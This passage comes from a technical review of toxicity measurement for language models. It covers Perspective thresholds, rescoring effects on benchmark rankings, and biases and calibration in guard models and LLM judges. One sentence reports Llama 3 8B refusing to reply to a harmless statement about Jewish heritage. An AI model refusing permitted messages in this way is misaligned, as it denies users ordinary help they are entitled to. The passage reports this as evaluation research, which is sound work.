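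HELM's results give some idea of how strong this correlation is. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-3 had a toxic fraction of 3.4% and a toxicity probability of 11.7%, compared with the 16% that independent flags would have given. On toxic prompts, the toxic fraction was 10.5% and the toxicity probability was 30.5%, compared with 43% for independent flags. Correlation therefore lowered the toxicity probability by a little over a quarter in both cases. These figures include correct flags, and false positives alone may be more or less correlated than flags overall.

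The number of continuations probably also explains most of the gap between the two benchmarks' results for GPT-3. Its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 0.50 in the study by Gehman and colleagues, which used 25 continuations per prompt, but 0.117 in HELM, which used five. If each continuation were flagged independently, a probability of 0.117 for five continuations would become 0.46 for 25. Because the flags are correlated, the true figure would be lower, so some of the gap must have another cause, such as chance or a different version of Perspective.

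*Aya Model* (2024), a report on a multilingual language model, states that both worst-case figures rise with the number of continuations. But researchers have compared results based on different numbers of continuations. Gehman and colleagues tested several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. One of these, a steering method called PPLM, took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for ordinary GPT-2, so they generated only ten continuations per prompt with PPLM and 25 with the other methods.

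On non-toxic prompts, PPLM had the lowest toxicity probability, at 0.17, followed by further training on harmless web text, at 0.23. If PPLM had been scored on 25 continuations, its figure could have been as high as 0.37 if its flags were independent, and would have stayed near 0.17 only if they were very highly correlated. The comparison therefore does not show which method was better.

Worst-case figures can still be useful because a low average can hide rare failures, and *GLaM* points out that even one toxic suggestion in 100 is likely to be very problematic for an application. But 25 continuations of one prompt do not correspond to anything in particular that users experience. The toxic fraction is easier to interpret. A company that expects a million answers a day can correct the fraction for false positives and multiply it by a million to estimate how many toxic answers its model will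 give each day.

The same problem can arise with comments. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), a study of online support for people whose abusers use technology against them, scored 10,845 Reddit comments and recorded whether each thread had at least one flagged comment. Longer threads are more likely to contain a false positive, and one is enough for the thread to count as flagged. The study also counted the flagged comments in each thread, which helps distinguish an isolated flag from persistent abuse.

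### Ranking models at different thresholds

In the next example, two invented models change places when the threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.8.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs scoring between 0.5 and 0.8 | 5% | 2% |
| Outputs scoring above 0.8 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Toxic fraction at a threshold of 0.5 | 5.5% | 4% |
| Toxic fraction at a threshold of 0.8 | 0.5% | 2% |

Neither threshold is enough to tell which model is more toxic, because that depends on how many of the flagged outputs people would also call toxic. Suppose raters agree with 60% of the flags between 0.5 and 0.8 and 90% of those above 0.8. Then 3.5% of Model A's outputs are flagged and toxic, compared with 3% of Model B's. But if Model A mostly writes harmless text about gay people, raters might agree with only 5% of its flags between 0.5 and 0.8. If that rate applies to both models, and raters agree with 40% of the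 flags above 0.8, the shares are 0.45% for Model A and 0.9% for Model B, so Model B is worse.

An evaluator can check whether the ranking of two models depends on the threshold, without any human ratings, by calculating each model's toxic fraction at every threshold. If one model has the higher fraction throughout, the threshold does not affect the ranking. If the order changes, people need to read outputs from the score range where the models differ.

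Hartmann and colleagues suggest using their archive of Perspective scores to measure how much the threshold affects results, but have not done so. Zhang and colleagues show a related effect in seven models. After toxic prompts, versions trained to follow instructions generally wrote less profanity and fewer insults than the others. Among outputs that scored at least 0.8 for toxicity, however, all the models had similarly high scores for profanity and insult. A text that scores this high usually contains profanity or an insult, whichever model wrote it, so comparing only such texts leaves out most of the difference between the models.

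Recent papers use a range of thresholds:

- **0.20:** Atil and colleagues (2025) used this threshold in TRuST.
- **0.5:** *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses it for answers from chat models. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* uses it for Reddit comments, citing earlier work.
- **0.7 and 0.8:** Zhang and colleagues (2026) read a selection of outputs that scored at least 0.7. They used 0.8 to compare highly toxic outputs and to pick prompts for further analysis, and acknowledged that this favours severe toxicity. They do not give the threshold behind their main toxicity probabilities.

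The threshold of 0.5 was easier to defend in 2020, when Gehman and colleagues understood Perspective's scores to be calibrated, than it was after Wu and Resnick found the scores too high on comments about news. In the studies listed here, only Atil and colleagues report choosing their threshold by testing it on labelled texts.

### Short and long outputs

RealToxicityPrompts limited output to 20 tokens, about 15 English words. This reduced the computation the test needed but led to the false flags on cut-off words that Welbl and colleagues noticed. Later tests allowed longer output, up to 100 tokens in *GLaM* and up to 512 in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*. Perspective tends to agree better with human raters on longer text.

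Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, or about 80 words. A continuation of 20 or even 100 tokens usually fits within that limit. The longest outputs in *PolygloToxicityPrompts* are 512 tokens, or roughly 380 English words, so Perspective would leave almost four-fifths of each one unscored.

The 501-character limit is easy to overlook because Perspective accepts much longer texts. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) reports that Perspective could score documents of up to about 20,000 characters. The study compared scores for whole documents with averages over chunks of 2,000 and 5,000 characters, then scored the training samples separately. If that limit applied, Perspective would have read only the first quarter of each 2,000-character chunk.

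An evaluator can split each output into pieces of 500 characters or less and flag the output if any piece scores above the threshold. But each additional piece adds a chance of a false positive. If each harmless piece has an independent 2% chance of being flagged, a harmless output of four pieces has a 7.8% chance of being flagged. With ten such outputs per prompt, a harmless model's toxicity probability (the chance that at least one output is flagged) is 55%.

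Splitting also makes models with longer answers look more toxic, even if they are equally harmless per word. *Aya Model* recorded the length of each output to check whether it correlated with the score. Such a correlation could come from false positives or from models actually becoming more toxic in longer answers, and telling the two apart would still take human ratings.

### Summaries instead of continuations

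A benchmark's toxicity figure also depends on the task the model is given. In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues gave five chat models 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, first in the original task and then with an instruction to summarise the input. They counted a response as flagged if Perspective scored it at 0.5 or higher. The table shows the share of responses flagged for the roughly 220 toxic prompts.

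| Model | Original task | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 0.5% | 17.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.2% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat | 3.2% | 21.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 5.9% | 24.4% |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 5.9% | 3.6% |

Llama 2 tied for the highest share of flagged responses in the original task but had by far the lowest share in the summaries. Its decline from about 13 flagged responses to eight could be due to chance, but the increases for the other four models are too large to be explained that way. For non-toxic prompts, Perspective flagged at most 0.5% of any model's summaries.

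Gugg and colleagues describe the change as alarming because companies often use language models to summarise text. But a faithful summary of an insult may have to repeat it. They asked the models for the core intent of the input "without adding, omitting or rephrasing", which is close to asking for the same words. Perspective may have correctly detected toxic language in the summaries, as with a translated insult, even if the models had not become more hostile. Nobody rated the responses, so we don't know how many of the flagged summaries a person would object to.

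The results on HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful help, support this reading. HarmBench's classifier checks whether the model complied with the request. Summarising reduced the share of harmful responses from 39% to 25% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 89% to 13% for Mistral. Whether summarising raises or lowers the score depends on what the classifier detects, since a summary of a request for bomb-making instructions contains no instructions, but a summary of a sentence with a slur may well contain the slur.

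The original task also produces so few flagged responses from chat models that a handful of false positives can decide the ranking. Qwen2's 0.5% is one flagged response, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's 3.2% is seven.

### A new version of Perspective at the same threshold

Gehman and colleagues published their prompts with Perspective scores in September 2020, and other researchers continued to use those scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same prompts in February 2023, the number scoring above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. They report a 49% reduction in both the preprint and the published version, but the counts in their table give 46%.

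Rescoring had an effect like raising the threshold. In the original set of full sentences, 50,000 scored at least 0.5 and 25,000 at least 0.75. After rescoring, about 24,900 scored at least 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 on the new version therefore flagged about as many sentences as 0.75 had on the old one, though not necessarily the same ones. A researcher who kept the threshold at 0.5 had in effect unknowingly adopted a stricter definition of toxic text.

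Some of the changes were clearly improvements. The score for the prompt "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and the score for one about an Indonesian football club called Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Both had counted as toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. The new version also reclassified 232 prompts as toxic, including one containing "bullshitters", whose score rose from 0.10 to 0.78. These examples had some of the largest score changes, so they do not show how often the new version was right.

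#### What happened to the rankings

HELM kept each model's scores from when the model was added, so it was comparing models scored by different versions of Perspective. In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the continuations of all 37 models. The toxic fraction on toxic prompts changed for 13 models, which changed the ranks of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd when its toxic fraction fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Models that HELM had added recently kept the same scores, as expected.

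A change of 1.7 percentage points could move a model 12 places because the models ranked 17th to 35th before rescoring all had toxic fractions between 8.5% and 10.7%. With about 220 toxic prompts and five continuations of each, the margin of error for a toxic fraction of 10% is at least 1.8 points, and more if continuations of the same prompt are correlated. A different sample of prompts might have reordered many of these models even if Perspective had not changed. The least toxic models were well separated from the rest, and rescoring hardly changed that separation.

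Rescoring also changed comparisons between detoxification methods. The developers of one method, UDDIA, had published their results only months earlier, taking the figures for competing methods from a 2021 paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the texts, UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. The other methods' figures also fell, and UDDIA did less well relative to them than in its own paper. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain such large differences.

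#### Old labels on the prompts

Many researchers scored new continuations with the current version of Perspective but kept the 2020 labels for the prompts. Updating those labels made models look more toxic. GPT-3's toxic fraction in HELM rose from 10.0% to 12.4% on toxic prompts and from 2.7% to 3.3% on other prompts, even though the continuations and their scores did not change.

Both figures can rise because some prompts moved from the toxic group to the non-toxic group. These prompts tended to be the mildest in the toxic group, so that group's average rose when they left. They were still harsher than most of the non-toxic prompts, so the non-toxic group's average rose when they joined. The model's toxic fraction over all prompts stayed the same. A paper that reports only results for non-toxic prompts could therefore show a rise in toxicity that comes entirely from relabelling.

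#### Keeping results comparable

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' continuations with the scores and the date of scoring, and rescore older continuations before comparing them with new results. They also suggest that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed set of control texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control scores have changed, all earlier models need rescoring.

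After Perspective closes, researchers can still use an open classifier to score old and new continuations together, but only if the old ones have been published. *Whispering Experts* (2024), a study of detoxification, had already replaced Perspective with another classifier because Perspective can change without notice. It otherwise followed RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each of 5,000 prompts.

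Results from a fixed classifier are repeatable but cannot be compared directly with older figures from Perspective. Gugg and colleagues ran Perspective and a ToxiGen classifier on the same responses to RealToxicityPrompts. The agreement between the two classifiers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A model's toxicity probability could therefore change considerably with the classifier, even if the prompts, number of continuations and threshold stayed the same.

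## Guard models and language-model judges as replacements

An evaluator can replace Perspective with another comment classifier, a hosted moderation service, a guard model or a general language model used as a judge. A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to classify prompts and answers according to a written safety policy. The table compares typical examples.

| Tool | What it learned from | What it receives | What sets the threshold |
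|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Comments labelled for Jigsaw | The output alone | A score that the evaluator chooses |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Training that involved GPT-4 | Whatever text the evaluator sends | OpenAI's own verdicts, or a score that the evaluator chooses |
| Llama Guard | Examples of safe and unsafe text | The user's prompt and the output | The probability of the word "unsafe" compared with "safe" |
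| Language-model judge | General training | Whatever the evaluator puts in the prompt | The wording of the question and its answer options |

Detoxify, trained on Jigsaw's data, is the most widely used open alternative, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18, but anyone can keep a fixed copy of the model.

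OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, as Perspective was, and sorts harm into 13 fixed categories. Its "latest" version is whichever model OpenAI currently runs, so scores can change without notice, as Perspective's did. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, mention that OpenAI used GPT-4 to train the endpoint, so it may share some of GPT-4's mistakes.

Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, names a category of harm. To get a score, an evaluator has to look at the numbers the model assigns to the two words before it writes either. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the standard conversion, in which u is the number for "unsafe" and s the number for "safe":

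probability of "unsafe" = e^u ÷ (e^u + e^s)

If u is 1 higher than s, the probability is 73%. Accepting whichever word is more probable amounts to a threshold of 0.5.

A language-model judge needs only a prompt, not special training. In *TriEval*, Srikantha, Singh and colleagues (2026) rejected Perspective because it can change between versions and measures only one kind of problem. They had Claude Haiku grade the answers of four models under a rubric instead. But Haiku, like Perspective, runs on its developer's servers, and it was also one of the four models being graded. If it gives higher grades to its own style of answer, it will look safer than the other three.

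### False positives on the word "you"

Yue and Vance compared seven language models with human raters on news comments from Civil Comments. Claude Haiku 5.5 and the small open model Qwen2.5 labelled all 1.25 million comments, and the other five labelled a 5% sample. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its human raters had called it toxic, and 7.6% of comments met that threshold.

Haiku got the same question as the raters but labelled 22% of the comments toxic. Many of the extra flags were on comments that address somebody. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article", but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you". The table shows how often different labellers flagged comments that the raters considered harmless.

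| Labeller | No "you" | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 17% | 52% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| A single human rater | 6% | 10% |

The count includes related words such as "your". Detoxify's rate also triples, but it starts so low that it rises by only about six percentage points, compared with 39 for Haiku.

To test whether comments that say "you" are ruder in ways most raters missed, Yue and Vance looked only at comments that no rater had voted toxic or assigned a subtype such as insult. Haiku still flagged 8% of those without "you" and 43% of those with four or more uses of it. The researchers also tried changing only the pronouns. Among clearly harmless replies deep in a thread, replacing "you" with "they" reduced the share Haiku flagged from 28% to 20%. In a separate set of harmless replies, changing "they" to "you" raised the share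 from 10% to 15%.

Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising with reply depth, when it actually fell slightly, because deeper replies address people more often. The false rise disappeared when Yue and Vance compared only comments with the same number of second-person words. Rewriting every "you" in the sample removed two-thirds of the false rise.

Making Haiku flag fewer comments reduced the distortion of the trend but did not remove it. Yue and Vance had Haiku rate each comment from 0 to 100 and flagged only as many comments as the raters had. The distortion fell from 1.19 to 0.39 percentage points per level of replies, still enough to turn the slight fall in the raters' trend into a rise. At the raters' flag rate, all seven models flagged harmless comments with four or more second-person words between 3.3 and 5.1 times as often as those with none. Gemma, an open model from Google, was the only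 one with no detectable distortion of the trend.

Telling Haiku in the prompt that addressing someone is not in itself toxic did not help either, and the distortion grew by 0.26 points. Letting it reason at length before answering added 0.83 points. Showing it the comment each reply was answering also made the distortion worse.

The bias was smaller on other forums. For comments from Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia discussion pages, Haiku answered the same question as each forum's own raters. It flagged harmless comments containing "you" 2.9 to 7.8 percentage points more often than harmless comments without it.

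The effect of second-person words largely disappeared in the chatbot conversations, a set of 78,874 turns that raters had labelled safe or unsafe. Perhaps "you" affects Haiku's judgments less when two parties are plainly talking to each other, though the experiment did not test this. Haiku still flagged turns with three or more second-person words more often than turns with none.

### How agreement with raters hides a bias

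People usually validate a judge by comparing its labels with human labels on a few hundred texts. The result is a single figure for all the texts together, which does not show where the mistakes are. Yue and Vance give an invented example in which 10% of comments are toxic at every depth from 0 to 6. A labeller catches 80% of the toxic comments. It wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones at depth 0 and one percentage point more at each further level. The share it flags is

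- at depth 0: 10% × 80% + 90% × 5% = 12.5%
- at depth 6: 10% × 80% + 90% × 11% = 17.9%

The labeller's output shows a steady rise in toxicity where there is none, even though its Cohen's kappa with the human labels is 0.58, higher than the 0.43 that Yue and Vance measured for a single human rater. A language-model judge can produce a false difference between two equally toxic chatbots in the same way.

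Yue and Vance proved that even a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 against the raters, flagging as many comments as they did, could produce a trend anywhere from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. Their language models agreed with the raters much less, with kappas between 0.10 and 0.33. Across all the labellers they tested, higher agreement usually went with a smaller distortion. But among the seven language models at the raters' flag rate, Sonnet agreed with the raters most and also distorted the trend most.

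Checking only texts that people consider harmless is more useful, because any trend in the flags on those texts comes from false positives. Haiku's flags on harmless comments rose by 1.02 points per level, while a single rater's rose by 0.01. An evaluator comparing two chatbots would calculate the false-positive rate on each one's harmless outputs.

### Identity terms and dialect

Newer models do much better than Perspective on some of the sentences it handled worst. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave the HateCheck sentences to four language models from Chinese companies in September 2026. All four had a balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences, above 95%. One, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, flagged 16% of the sentences that quote hate speech to object to it, compared with 84% for Perspective in 2020. But HateCheck has been public for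 years, so its sentences may have been in the models' training data.

To isolate the effect of identity terms, Wang and Song used 421 templates, each filled in turn with the names of seven groups. Most of the differences in false positives between groups came from the test itself. GLM-5.3-Flash flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But eight of the 13 harmless sentences it flagged about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On sentences that differed only in the group named, the excess was 3.6 percentage points.

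The differences in missed hate were real. Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. The models' explanations suggest that they sometimes read hostility toward women as personal rather than hateful. Hy4, for example, described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict, but this contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed hate against women. The contrast might matter less if the models were asked about toxicity instead of hate, since personal dislike can be toxic too.

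Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap for women did not shrink by a statistically significant amount. Hy4 missed more of the hate against immigrants, whom the definition does not list, and its explanations sometimes cited that omission. Its excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Whoever writes the policy for a judge or guard model can change its error rates this way without noticing.

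Audits of hosted services are harder to interpret. Achara and Chhabra compared how often four services, including Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint, flagged Jigsaw's comments about different groups. The gaps were largest for sexual orientation, and OpenAI had the largest of all. Google's general moderation service had the smallest gaps, but it also flagged the most comments, and a service that flagged everything would have no gaps. Unequal flag rates may also reflect real differences in toxicity between comments about the groups. Proebsting and colleagues instead measured false positives and found them unevenly spread across groups for Llama Guard, OpenAI, Google and Claude.

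Chat models also sometimes refuse to answer harmless messages that mention identity. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which refused to respond to "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" because a response might seem discriminatory. Refusing a message is different from rating it as toxic, but such a model is worth testing on similar sentences before it is used as a judge.

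The closest evidence on dialect comes from reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training so that it learns to write what people prefer. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on matching texts in African American English and mainstream white English. The models predicted human preferences 4% less accurately on average for the African American English texts, and often gave those texts lower scores. These results suggest that replacing comment classifiers with language models does not remove dialect bias, though they are not false-positive rates for toxicity, because reward models judge overall quality.

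### Overconfident guard models

Some evaluators want to accept a tool's confident verdicts and send only the uncertain ones to people. This works only if the tool's confidence is well calibrated. Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks by grouping verdicts with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If a model's average confidence is 95% on a group of 100 verdicts and 75 of them are correct, the gap is 20 points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

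For verdicts on chatbot answers, this error averaged 11% for the best model, MD-Judge, 24% for Llama Guard 3, and 28% for the worst model. On one test set of prompts, most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had confidence above 90%, so confidence was little help in telling sound verdicts from doubtful ones.

Calibration also depended on which chatbot wrote the answer. Llama Guard's calibration error was 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 and 49% on answers from Solar, so its confidence scores may not be equally reliable for two models in the same comparison.

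Temperature scaling, which divides u and s by a constant fitted to labelled examples, improved the calibration of verdicts on answers. It does not change which of the two is larger, so at a threshold of 0.5 the model flags the same answers as before, including the false positives.

Asking a judge for its confidence may not help either. In Wang and Song's study, MiniMax gave a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84% of its mistakes. But stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better for two of the other models, GLM and DeepSeek.

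### Correcting the estimate with human labels

Error rates borrowed from another collection can make an estimate worse. A safer method is to have people label a random sample of the outputs under evaluation. Prediction-powered inference combines those labels with the classifier's flags on all the outputs:

estimate = toxic share of the sample + w × (flagged share of all outputs − flagged share of the sample)

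In the basic version, the weight w is 1. Suppose a classifier flags 1,200 of a model's 10,000 outputs, or 12%. People then label 500 outputs chosen at random:

| | People say toxic | People say harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 425 | 430 |
| Total | 50 | 450 | 500 |

People judged 10% of the sample toxic. But the classifier flagged 14% of the sample and only 12% of all outputs, so by chance the sample probably contains too many toxic texts. The estimate is

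10% + 1 × (12% − 14%) = 8%

The margin of error is about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the human labels alone. The method requires no assumptions about the classifier's error rates on other texts, because the human-labeled sample is used to estimate its errors on the texts being scored. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

The refined version, PPI++, chooses w from the data so that a poor classifier has less influence on the estimate. In this example, the best weight is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 8.8% with a margin of about 1.8 points.

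The gain shrinks when toxic outputs are rare and most flags are false. In the earlier example of an invented model, the prevalence is 0.5%, the true-positive rate is 80% and the false-positive rate is 3.8%. Compared with using human labels alone, a weight of 1 would make the margin of error nearly three times as wide, and the best weight, about 0.09, would make it only 4% narrower.

The evaluator can get a more precise estimate by having people read every flagged output and a random sample of the rest. Of 10,000 outputs from that model, about 418 would be flagged, 40 of them toxic, and the 9,582 unflagged outputs would include another ten toxic ones. Reading all 418 flagged outputs and a random 582 of the others, each counted as about 16 outputs, still takes 1,000 labels but reduces the margin of error from roughly 0.41 points to 0.24.

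Design-based supervised learning applies the same principle to statistics such as trends and differences between groups. The researcher decides in advance how likely each text is to be chosen for human labelling, then weights each label by the inverse of that probability. A model predicts labels for the remaining texts, and the researcher uses the human labels to correct those predictions.

Yue and Vance developed a version called Threadsafe, which selects more of the comments that most affect the trend and have the least predictable labels. In simulations on comments that already had human labels, about 1,000 labels were usually enough to rule out the rise measured with Haiku, but even 8,000 were not enough to distinguish the slight fall measured with human raters from no trend. Threadsafe's intervals were about three-quarters as wide as those from design-based supervised learning.

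Human labelling takes time. Two researchers spent more than 300 hours in total on the annotation for *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*. The labels also define what the corrected estimate measures, so an evaluator who hires different raters, or more of them per text, may get a different estimate even if no one made a mistake.

### What a successor would need

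Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements for a public tool to replace Perspective, based on their account of what went wrong with it.

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Each result identifies a fixed version of the tool |
| Validity | The documentation states what the tool measures and where it stops working |
| Context | The tool accepts information about the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
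| Uncertainty | The score reflects how much people agree |
| Languages | Developers test each language and publish the results separately |
| Independence | No company controls the tool, and it does not grade models trained on its own labels |
| Transparency | Outsiders can inspect the model, its training data and the rating instructions |
| Legitimacy | Affected communities help to define toxicity, and their disagreements stay visible |
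| Accountability | Independent auditors test the tool continuously, and its maintainers publish what they fix |
| Sustainability | Several institutions pay for it, so that no single one can end it |

Hartmann and colleagues judge that no available classifier meets both of their first two requirements, validity and reproducibility. In their view, Detoxify falls short on validity, guard models on reproducibility, and OpenAI's endpoint on both. They did not test these tools against their requirements or estimate what a successor would cost.

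Some of the requirements also conflict. A tool that records who is speaking and publishes details about its raters has to handle more personal data, often about people who are already targets of abuse. This matters less for generated text, where the most useful context is usually the user's request.

Until a successor exists, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with calibrated scores reported alongside them. Researchers who use a language-model judge should publish its settings and full prompt.

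### The archive of Perspective scores

To preserve what they could of Perspective, the same researchers sent it about 6.2 million texts from 77 datasets between May and August 2026 and received scores for 5.9 million. Most of the failures were in languages that Perspective does not support. Their archive holds six scores for each text, including toxicity, insult and threat. It also records the date and time of each request, because Perspective does not report which version of its model is running.

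The datasets include Civil Comments, HateCheck, ToxicChat and RealToxicityPrompts. A developer can run a new classifier on the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, which users must get from the original datasets. Some posts from social networks may no longer be available.

Researchers cannot use the archive to score a new chatbot's answers. They also cannot use it to confirm a figure published in 2021, because all its scores come from the classifier version running in mid-2026.

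Someone could train a model to imitate the archived scores, but it would also learn Perspective's mistakes. Researchers already do something similar with the older scores in RealToxicityPrompts. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) trained toxicity detectors on texts from that set, labelling the top 40% by score as toxic and the bottom 40% as harmless. They labelled the test texts by the same rule, so the test measures agreement with Perspective.

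Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release Perspective's models, as far as it has the right to, and the instructions for its raters. Evaluators could use the models to score new outputs and have people check the scores.
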